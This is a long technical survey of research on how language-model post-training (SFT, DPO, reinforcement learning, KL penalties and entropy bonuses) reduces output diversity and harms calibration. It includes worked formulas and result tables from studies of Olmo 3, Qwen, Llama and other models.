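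There is some evidence that token entropy reflects variety in ideas as well as wording. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) measured semantic diversity as the distance between vector representations of several responses to one prompt. Higher entropy per token went with much greater semantic diversity, and the relationship was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models. But this result comes from comparing models, tasks and prompts without changing their entropy, and some prompts allow both more phrasings and more ideas. A bonus that raises entropy during training may add a different mix of the two.

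Jin and colleagues also found that the bonus reduced overconfidence. GRPO raised the average log-probability per token of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Positive coefficients reduced both changes, and the negative one increased them. However, these probabilities depend on a response's wording as well as its answer. A model whose wording becomes more random gives each text a lower probability even if it is just as sure of its answer, so the result doesn't establish that the bonus keeps answers calibrated.

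### Exchanging entropy for reward

If entropy is useful, why does successful training destroy so much of it? Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families using three algorithms and no KL term. Entropy fell towards zero as performance rose. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple curve fitted the results well:

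R = − a × e^H + b

where R is performance on validation problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each case. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy runs out. When H is small, e^H is close to 1 + H, so the curve is nearly straight and each unit of lost entropy goes with about the same gain.

Becoming more accurate lowers a model's entropy, because wrong answers tend to be much more varied than right ones. This would produce the curve even if a model didn't have to lose entropy to gain reward. Jin and colleagues tested whether the loss is necessary by using an adaptive bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept improving while entropy stayed around that level.

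The extra entropy improved results little, though. The adaptive run ended with an entropy of 0.31, against 0.018 for an ordinary GRPO run, but its average accuracy on mathematics was only 45.4%, against 45.0%. A higher pass@64, which might indicate a wider range of solutions, did not require that much entropy. The adaptive run scored 73.8% against the GRPO run's 71.3%, but another ordinary run, with fewer updates per batch, reached 74.4% with an entropy of 0.12. On coding and instruction following, which it was not trained on, the adaptive run was about three points less accurate than the first GRPO run.

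Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely also have high advantages. Cui and colleagues prefer to slow this loss by limiting updates on the tokens where the pattern is strongest, using methods called Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the verl training library, lists average improvements over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the two methods scored 48.2% and 49.5% by majority vote, about the same as training with no entropy control.

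### The case for the bonus

The bonus makes most sense as an aid to exploration. A model can't learn from a correct solution that it never samples, and a little extra randomness may lead it to sample one. Shen proves that, for a simplified model, the gradient of the reward is at most twice the entropy, so learning must stall as entropy approaches zero. On this view, the spread of answers is a means to higher accuracy, and it doesn't matter if the finished model has lost that spread.

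Some of the randomness also falls at positions where a different token can begin a different line of reasoning, so a token-level bonus could preserve variety of substance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found that entropy is higher at words that guide or connect steps of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". Models also tended to check and correct their own work when entropy was high, and rare solutions coincided with high entropy. A plain bonus treats positions that guide the reasoning like any others. Even SIREN, which selects for them, most often picks words such as "Given", "To" and "Consider", which can open a new approach or restate the old one.

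Cheng and colleagues use entropy to decide where the model learns, rather than rewarding it directly. They add a term to the advantage of tokens at uncertain positions, which reinforces the choices the model makes there. This does not necessarily preserve entropy. When Jin and colleagues tried it, entropy collapsed slightly further than under ordinary GRPO, although average accuracy on mathematics rose by half a point.

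The best result for a plain bonus comes from Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the bonus to GRPO raised average accuracy from 34.9% to 40.8%, and the average of pass@8, pass@16 and pass@32 from 61.6% to 65.3%. But GRPO alone had lowered the model's accuracy from 37.8% to 34.9%, so the bonus probably helped in part by preventing that damage. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO worked normally, the bonus added about one point to accuracy and two to pass@16.

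### Entropy over meanings

Cao and colleagues' own method, SENT, uses entropy over answers. For each training problem, it samples eight responses and groups those with the same final answer to estimate the model's answer-level spread, or *semantic entropy*. But SENT uses this estimate only to order the training problems, starting with those on which the model's answers mostly agree. To slow the collapse during training, it applies a KL penalty at low-entropy token positions, with a larger β where Cui and colleagues' analysis predicts the greatest loss of entropy. On the smaller model, SENT raised accuracy to 44.0% and the pass@k average to 68.6%.

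A good reason not to reward semantic entropy here is that a mathematics problem usually has one correct final answer, so a model could increase its semantic entropy only by giving more wrong answers. A developer might want variety among correct solutions, but grouping by final answer puts all of those in one group.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines *effective entropy*, which sums −π log π over correct responses only, so a model gains nothing by spreading probability over wrong responses. However, two wordings of the same proof still count as separate responses, and the total also rises when the model is correct more often. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that variety of strategy requires a separate test. When they compared equal numbers of correct solutions to the same problems, the model trained with effective entropy used more distinct strategies.

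## Output diversity measured before and after tuning

To find out whether tuning has made a model repetitive, researchers usually sample several responses to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. If the developer has released a checkpoint from every stage of training, researchers can also see which stages reduced the variety. The result depends heavily on the measure, because a model can gain variety by one measure while losing most of it by another.

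### Four measures and their blind spots

The simplest method counts distinct n-grams. Long texts repeat common words even when they are varied, so *expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) corrects for length. If the responses contain T n-grams, U of them different, and the vocabulary has V entries, then

EAD = U / ( V × ( 1 − (1 − 1/V)^T ) )

The denominator is the average number of different items in T random draws from the vocabulary. Like other n-gram measures, EAD measures diversity of wording, not meaning.

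*Embedding distance* estimates how much responses differ in meaning by comparing their vector representations, usually from a small network such as Sentence-BERT. It equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs, so identical responses score 0 and unrelated ones score close to 1. It doesn't sort responses into answer classes, although many papers call it semantic diversity. "The city should raise the tax" and "The city should lower the tax" take opposite positions, but their vectors may be close together because the sentences share a topic and almost all their words.

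A *contradiction classifier* looks for such opposites. It estimates the probability that one text implies another and the probability that it contradicts it. The score is

1 − average of ( P(implies) − P(contradicts) )

over all pairs. It is near 0 when the responses imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when contradiction outweighs agreement. These classifiers learn from single sentences, so one common approach compares the first sentence of one response with the first of another, the second with the second, and so on. That can go wrong when two responses make the same points in a different order. The score also can't tell a model that voices two defensible views from one that is confused about the facts.

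The *Vendi score* converts similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. For K responses, one divides the K × K table of cosine similarities by K, finds its eigenvalues λ, and computes

exp( − Σ λ ln λ )

Eight copies each of two unrelated texts have a Vendi score of exactly 2. If the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.9, as two opposing arguments about the same tax might, the score is only 1.2. Sixteen paraphrases of a single answer, each with a similarity of 0.88 to the others, would score 1.9. A score near 2 can therefore mean two different answers or one answer worded many ways.

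### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied all four measures to 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested topics, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. When a model reasoned before answering, they measured only the final answer.

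The checkpoints come from one base model and three training pipelines. The Think pipeline starts with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then applies DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. The Instruct pipeline has the same three stages but uses different data. Its SFT continues from the Think SFT checkpoint, using about 2.2 million examples that come from a wider range of sources and have no reasoning traces. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

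The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Pipeline | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Think's Vendi score was 1.3, so its 16 solutions were almost interchangeable by this measure. The Vendi score uses the same similarities as the embedding distance, so its fall isn't independent evidence that diversity was lost.

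Wording, by contrast, became more varied on average, with EAD across the 15 tasks rising from 0.43 to 0.58 in both full pipelines, although it fell on some tasks, including GSM8K. For stories, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express nearly the same content in varied language. But base models often get stuck in loops at low temperatures, which would lower their EAD, so part of the rise may be due to tuning having stopped the looping.

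The sampling settings also hide some variety. The experiment used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p cut-off of 95%, which discards the least likely tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, the temperature reduces the 10% to 2.5%, and the cut-off then removes that token. A position that depended on that token would never appear in the samples, even if the model would take it one time in ten without these settings.

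To check the effect of temperature, Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended temperature of 1, which gave an embedding distance of 0.37. The lower temperature had cut this distance by only 11%, compared with the 62% lost in Think's SFT, so temperature is unlikely to explain the main result. But the check covers only the base model, and the lower temperature may have hidden more rare answers in the tuned models.

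### What the KL penalty can't explain

Most of the narrowing in Think happened before training introduced a reward. The SFT examples came from two teachers with similar styles. The Instruct pipeline continued from the narrowed checkpoint on broader data and recovered a median of 40% of the lost distance. Narrowing at this stage is therefore partly reversible, and the breadth of the data seems to matter. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also differed in content and format, and retraining a narrowed model may itself have effects.

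DPO is the only stage here with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, built into its loss. It still lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points on average, though the effect varied widely by task. Diversity fell 63 points on CRUXEval, where models predict what a program does, but rose 21 on GSM8K. DPO lowered Think's diversity only slightly, perhaps because little was left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's responses are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers are alike too, which gives DPO only a weak signal.

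None of the pipelines used a KL penalty in the reinforcement-learning stage, so a penalty can't explain the 93% that RL-Zero kept. The result also isn't good evidence that dropping the penalty preserves variety, because no matching run included one. A simpler explanation is that most RL-Zero models changed little. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In blind comparisons of stories, a language-model judge preferred theirs to the base model's about half the time.

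A model's outputs can stay diverse overall after tuning while its correct answers become less varied. After extended training on code, one RL-Zero model solved about two-thirds of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, far more than the base model did. The embedding distance between all its programs was 0.44, slightly higher than the base model's 0.41, but among correct programs it was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

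To test whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning. On most tasks the answers were about as alike as before, which suggests that the narrowness lies in the model's weights and not in the format. The three summarization tasks are an exception, which they don't discuss. There the embedding distance roughly doubled, for example from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles. But the summaries also got much worse, so the added variety may have been mostly bad summaries. On the same news articles, the share that a judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

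### Contested topics

PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, shows how far the four measures can disagree.

| Measure on PRISM | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero, general rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Vendi score | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Contradiction score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

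Embedding distance fell by 78% in both full pipelines, even though the wording became far more varied. The contradiction score barely changed in Think, staying above 1, but fell below 1 in Instruct. Think's similar-looking answers may therefore still take different positions, or the model may just be contradicting itself. Karouzos and colleagues say they cannot tell which.

Think's large losses of output diversity were not limited to contested topics. The paper describes the model's losses on value-laden tasks as its steepest, citing PRISM and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Diversity fell 79% on TruthfulQA, but it fell 80% on XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, and only 48% on WildBench, the paper's other test of value pluralism.

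The base model is also an awkward point of comparison for these prompts, because it hasn't learned to answer questions. Some of its variety probably comes from off-topic replies, and a judge preferred Think's and Instruct's responses to the base model's more than 90% of the time. Embedding distance also doesn't show which positions disappeared after tuning. Identifying them requires classifying the responses by position, as opinion surveys do.

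### Raising the KL penalty

A more direct way to test the KL penalty is to change β and measure diversity again. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early attempt in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained LLaMA 7B, now a very old model, to summarize Reddit posts, using SFT followed by PPO at β = 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after RLHF than after SFT alone, in both n-grams and embeddings, but the contradiction classifier showed no meaningful difference.

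Summaries of different posts had also become slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues took as a sign that the model tended toward one style regardless of the input. Choosing the best of 16 SFT samples with the same reward model didn't make summaries more alike by n-gram or embedding measures, so the reward model alone didn't cause the change. The researchers saw no meaningful loss of diversity in models trained to follow general instructions, but suspected that their measures worked poorly on long responses.

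Raising β made the summaries worse, as one would expect from a model held closer to its starting point, but it also made summaries of the same post less diverse. The ideal solution can't keep losing diversity as β grows, because it approaches the SFT model, which was more varied than the RLHF model. Either diversity would have recovered at a larger β, or training was not reaching the ideal solution.

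*SuperHF* (2023) reports that a KL penalty preserved output diversity in a method that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated supervised training. Without the penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar completions. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, its completions were about as varied as those of the base LLaMA model, and the reward was only slightly lower.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, tested the penalty on a task where one can count distinct answers exactly. Their single-layer transformer had to find routes through a network of 100 nodes. Given a start and a destination, it wrote a list of nodes, and any valid route earned a reward of 1. The model had already learned from ten random routes for each training pair, so it began with several ways to reach most destinations. They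 measured diversity by counting the different correct routes in 100 attempts.

Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, then kept losing routes until it produced only one for each pair. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the model that no longer makes mistakes, each update on average makes the choice of next node less evenly split among the valid options or leaves it unchanged. Accuracy on new pairs fell as the model lost routes.

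With the penalty, the model kept many routes, and a larger β preserved more of them, but it made more mistakes on the training pairs. The theory explains both effects. When training settles, the probability π(k) of moving to node k is either zero or proportional to

π_ref(k) × exp( p(k) / β )

where p(k) is the chance that a move to k ends in a valid route. The penalty keeps a valid move from becoming very rare if the reference model made it fairly often. It also holds back a good move that the reference model rarely made. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the penalty to help when the reference model is already capable and to get in the way when it is weak. The formula also allows a probability of zero, so a route that the model has completely stopped using can stay lost despite the penalty.

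The planning study is the cleaner test, because every valid route earns the same reward and a new route can't be mistaken for new wording. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the reward model scored each summary differently, so even ideal training would have favoured some over others. But their setting is closer to ordinary RLHF. Equal rewards also don't guarantee that the KL penalty will work in a larger model, as the collapsed runs in the 1-or-2 experiment showed. The two results are compatible if the penalty can preserve variety under good conditions but β alone doesn't determine how much survives.

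### Evidence from more models

Models other than Olmo 3, a single family with unusual training data, also narrow during SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers. They used Self-BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, to measure the overlap among each model's responses to two sets of writing prompts. Overlap increased after fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On short prompts, Mistral-12B's score rose from 13 to 45. A language-model judge rated the fine-tuned models' quality higher in all 12 comparisons.

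The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories. Its responses overlapped heavily even before this fine-tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the overlap to earlier post-training, which had led the model to attempt step-by-step reasoning about a story. A model treated as an untuned baseline may therefore already produce a narrow range of responses.

Klypa and Cherednichenko also used NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark of prompts that invite many different answers. It scores responses from 1 to 10, using a trained classifier to detect meaningful differences between them, which comes closer to counting answer classes than n-grams or embeddings do. They compared several loss functions for SFT, and models trained with losses that reduced overlap in wording generally also scored better on NoveltyBench. Wording and content seem to have narrowed together in these models, unlike in Olmo 3.

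*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a broad survey by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, looked at open-ended requests. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it found that aligned models of many families and sizes gave very similar outputs. A survey of finished models shows how common the problem is, but not whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning causes it.

The reward-based stage has its own measurable effect on diversity in many models. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced diversity in most of the settings it tested. Llama models produced more diverse outputs than Qwen models of similar size, so two developers could use the same penalty and get quite different levels of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measured diversity in next-token predictions separately from diversity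 in whole outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

### Lost variety or lost mistakes?

A good objection to all these measurements is that losing some variety is desirable. Wrong answers tend to be more varied than right ones, so a model's answers become more uniform as it makes fewer mistakes, which looks like collapse when measured by embedding distance.

Karouzos and colleagues address the objection by measuring the distance both for all 16 responses and for the correct ones alone. Part of the fall in the overall distance occurs among correct responses, and the rest comes from errors that the model no longer makes. The last column of the table gives the share that occurs among correct responses, calculated from the paper's distances for the base and final Instruct models.

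| Task | Base: all / correct | Instruct: all / correct | Share of the fall found among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying format instructions) | 0.349 / 0.333 | 0.154 / 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 / 0.119 | 0.057 / 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 / 0.135 | 0.078 / 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 / 0.196 | 0.069 / 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 / 0.145 | 0.101 / 0.087 | 60% |
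| HumanEval | 0.411 / 0.123 | 0.093 / 0.091 | 10% |

Fewer errors account for nearly all of the lost diversity on HumanEval, where the base model rarely wrote a working program, but only a small part of it on IFEval. In mathematics, most of the loss was among correct solutions. Karouzos and colleagues report that 38% of the loss on MBPP was among correct solutions, but their distances imply 62%, and 38% is the share due to fewer errors. Their figures for the other tasks also differ somewhat from those used here, though the overall pattern is similar.

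The split isn't perfectly fair to either model, because a prompt counts only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's correct responses therefore come from easier prompts on average. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem also all have the same final answer, so when they become more alike, the model has lost methods or ways of explaining them rather than answers.

Still, the loss of wrong answers can matter when a user takes several samples. On GSM8K, a majority vote over 16 responses raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers varied while its correct answers agreed. The same vote raised Think's accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

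The loss was more harmful on TruthfulQA, where tuning removed some of the right answers without making the usual answer any better. The base model answered 10% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, and 28.5% correctly at least once in 16 attempts. For Think and Instruct, the first figure was between 8% and 9%, and the second was below 20%.

### Counting only good responses

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, take the objection further and argue that only the variety among good outputs has practical value. They call this *effective semantic diversity*. In its simplest form, it is

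number of different valid outputs / number of outputs sampled

The test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each task specified an input format but let the model decide what to do with the input. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. This rule sorts programs into exact classes of meaning without using another language model as a judge. The experiment compared base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using 32 programs per task.

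Suppose an SFT model generates 32 programs, of which 16 are valid and 12 of those behave differently from one another. Its score is 12/32, or 0.38. A preference-tuned model that generates 30 valid programs out of 32, with 15 distinct behaviors, scores 15/32, or 0.47. The preference-tuned model produces more usable variety, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates, compared with a quarter for the SFT model.

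Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models had higher effective diversity than SFT models, by about 0.8 standard deviations, even though their code varied less in its tokens, structure and embeddings. The advantage came from writing more valid programs. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, by about 1.3 standard deviations. The advantage in effective diversity was clear for models trained with reinforcement learning, but the difference between DPO and SFT was too small to be statistically reliable.

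The scoring rule for these comparisons averages over pairs of programs and counts a pair with one valid and one broken program as different, so broken programs can raise the score. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, while a model that wrote the same working program 32 times would score zero. The comparison restricted to valid programs avoids this problem, and preference tuning looks worse in that comparison.

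Another experiment used 100 creative-writing prompts, and a language model rated the quality of each story and how much the stories' ideas overlapped. Preference tuning made the stories more varied in wording but much more alike in ideas. When the score accounted for quality, the preference-tuned models again scored higher.

The quality-adjusted score is a poor measure of whether a model has kept its uncertainty, because it depends on the number of different good outputs and not on how often the model gives each one. On a contested question, someone also has to decide which positions are valid. If a judge rates an unpopular but reasonable view as low quality, a model can drop that view with little or no loss in score.

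## Calibration measured before and after tuning

Calibration depends on how often the model gives each answer, unlike a count of distinct good answers. To test whether tuning damages calibration, researchers first have to decide what counts as the model's confidence. They have used three quantities, which can give different results.

### Where the confidence comes from

Reading a model's confidence from its next-token probabilities takes the least compute. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists options A to D, and the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. This works less well for free text, where an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings.

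*Answer frequency*, the share of sampled responses that fall in the largest answer class, avoids that problem but takes dozens of responses per question.

Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is and take the number or phrase it writes. A model could give the same answer in all 50 samples and still write that it is 60% sure. In a hybrid method called *P(True)*, researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token for "true".

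Stated confidence is part of the text that a reward scores, so the reward can encourage or discourage it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports the scores that a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave to different ways of phrasing an answer. Plain statements scored 4.0, those expressing certainty 0.8, and those expressing doubt −1.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful statements corresponds to a 99.7% probability that the plain one is preferred.

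### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy − average confidence |

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total. Here is an example with 100 questions and only three occupied bins.

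| Bin | Questions | Average confidence | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 50% | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 80–90% | 30 | 85% | 80% | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 97% | 82% | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. Most of the error comes from the answers with the highest confidence.

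A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 70% confident on every question and right on 70% of them has an ECE of zero. Many papers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The ECE also depends on which probabilities are binned. Suppose a model always gives its top option of four 90%, splits the rest evenly, and is right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.20 if only the top option is binned, but 0.10 if all four are, because the other three are each off by less than 7 points. ECE values are therefore much safer to compare within one study than between studies.

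### The early findings

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the large base models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, and the researchers wouldn't have expected good calibration if the model hadn't seen the options first.

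"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" includes a quick test of models after RLHF. The models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. It plots GPT-4's confidence in each option against accuracy on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training hurt its calibration significantly. The comparison covers all of post-training, so the damage could have come from SFT, the reward or the way OpenAI optimized the reward.

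### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests reduce an answer to one token, so they can't show whether a model that answers in sentences is calibrated about the meaning of its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this kind of calibration in more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The questions came from GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on sharp bin edges.

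The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. The examples in the sentence prompt deliberately varied their phrasing, so a model could vary its wording and still be calibrated about its answers. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

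Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because of overconfidence. To see which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is much better evidence that preference training harms calibration than the GPT-4 plot, although it covers one model family and one DPO recipe.

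### Why pretraining gives calibration

Nothing in pretraining mentions calibration over meanings, so why does it appear? The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer is that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers a model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

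If the model moved to 60% confidence on all such questions, the loss would fall to 0.673. Training that steadily lowers the loss should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in the sense of answer frequency, if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss.

But a language model has to make the correction one token at a time. To make all "Paris" answers less likely, it must adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has written anything that settles the answer. The correction is therefore easy only if the model can predict from the question alone how its responses will divide among the answer classes, though it doesn't need to predict which class is right.

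Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on Qwen2.5 base models by training a small add-on for each one to predict the model's distribution of final answers. Where the add-on predicted that distribution well, the model was usually well calibrated. Their argument assumes that pretraining finds all the easy corrections, an assumption they support with only partial proofs. They also expect calibration only on questions like those in the training data, so TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, could be an exception.

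Ordinary rewards give no such guarantee. Suppose a model's calibrated probabilities for two answers are 70% and 30%, and a checker gives a reward of 1 for the right answer. Sampling in proportion to those probabilities gets an average reward of 0.58, while always giving the likelier answer gets 0.70. The reward therefore pushes the model away from calibrated sampling even if it starts there. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing blindly is better than admitting ignorance.

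*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a similar argument and tests it by tuning Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. SFT reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Since Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, some of the damage to calibration must be reversible. But the training data covered all seven test tasks and included practice at judging answers, so the model may not have become better calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

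Reinforcement learning can produce a well-calibrated model. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), Qwen3-4B predicted the probability that altering a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and its reward was the log-likelihood of the real outcome. The ECE was 0.04 with PPO but 0.29 with GRPO. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards caused the difference. Once most of the sampled predictions are above 50%, rewards vary more when the event fails to happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Without that step, GRPO was as well calibrated as PPO. Rewards of this kind are designed to train calibrated confidence, and ordinary preference training doesn't use them.

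### Reasoning can make a model underconfident

Before working through a hard mathematics problem, a model usually can't predict which answer it will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expected step-by-step reasoning to make models miscalibrated. They found that it did, even in base models that were calibrated when they answered the same problems immediately.

The base models became underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach 42, while the other 20 make different mistakes and reach different numbers. The confidence in 42 is 60%, but when attempts split this way, the most common answer is nearly always right.

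Concentrating probability on the leading answer would improve calibration here, up to a point. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's performance on AIME 2024 during GRPO training on mathematics. Average confidence rose and overconfidence grew substantially, even as reasoning became more accurate. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this is modest evidence about the size of the effect.

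### Measurements on recent models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the multiple-choice comparison with six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, counting the confidence in all four options. The ECE on MMLU averaged 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned ones, or 0.22 when the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma. Accuracy improved in every pair, so ECE rose because confidence grew much faster than accuracy.

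Tuned models were also worse calibrated than base models when asked about their confidence, whether it was measured by P(True), stated percentages or phrases such as "very high". On average, they were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer, depending on the measure, when it appeared as their own message than when the same answer came from the user. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-5.2, so outsiders can't check how much of its overconfidence came from tuning.

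The most alarming figures come from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five pairs of base and tuned models on about 22,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. It reports that tuning multiplied the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence by 10 to 35. Some increase is natural, because the tuned models gave far more answers, right and wrong, with that much confidence. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, show how often those confident answers were right.

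| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Confident answers right, base | Confident answers right, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 0.26 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.02 | 0.26 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.07 | 0.37 | 96% | 77% |

This is still a large deterioration, but the measure may exaggerate it. Huang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a response, so predictable filler raises it. If a model gives a name with probability 0.6 and adds nine near-certain tokens around it, its confidence is 0.6^(1/10), or 0.95. A tuned model that answers in full sentences could therefore appear more confident than a base model that writes only the name.

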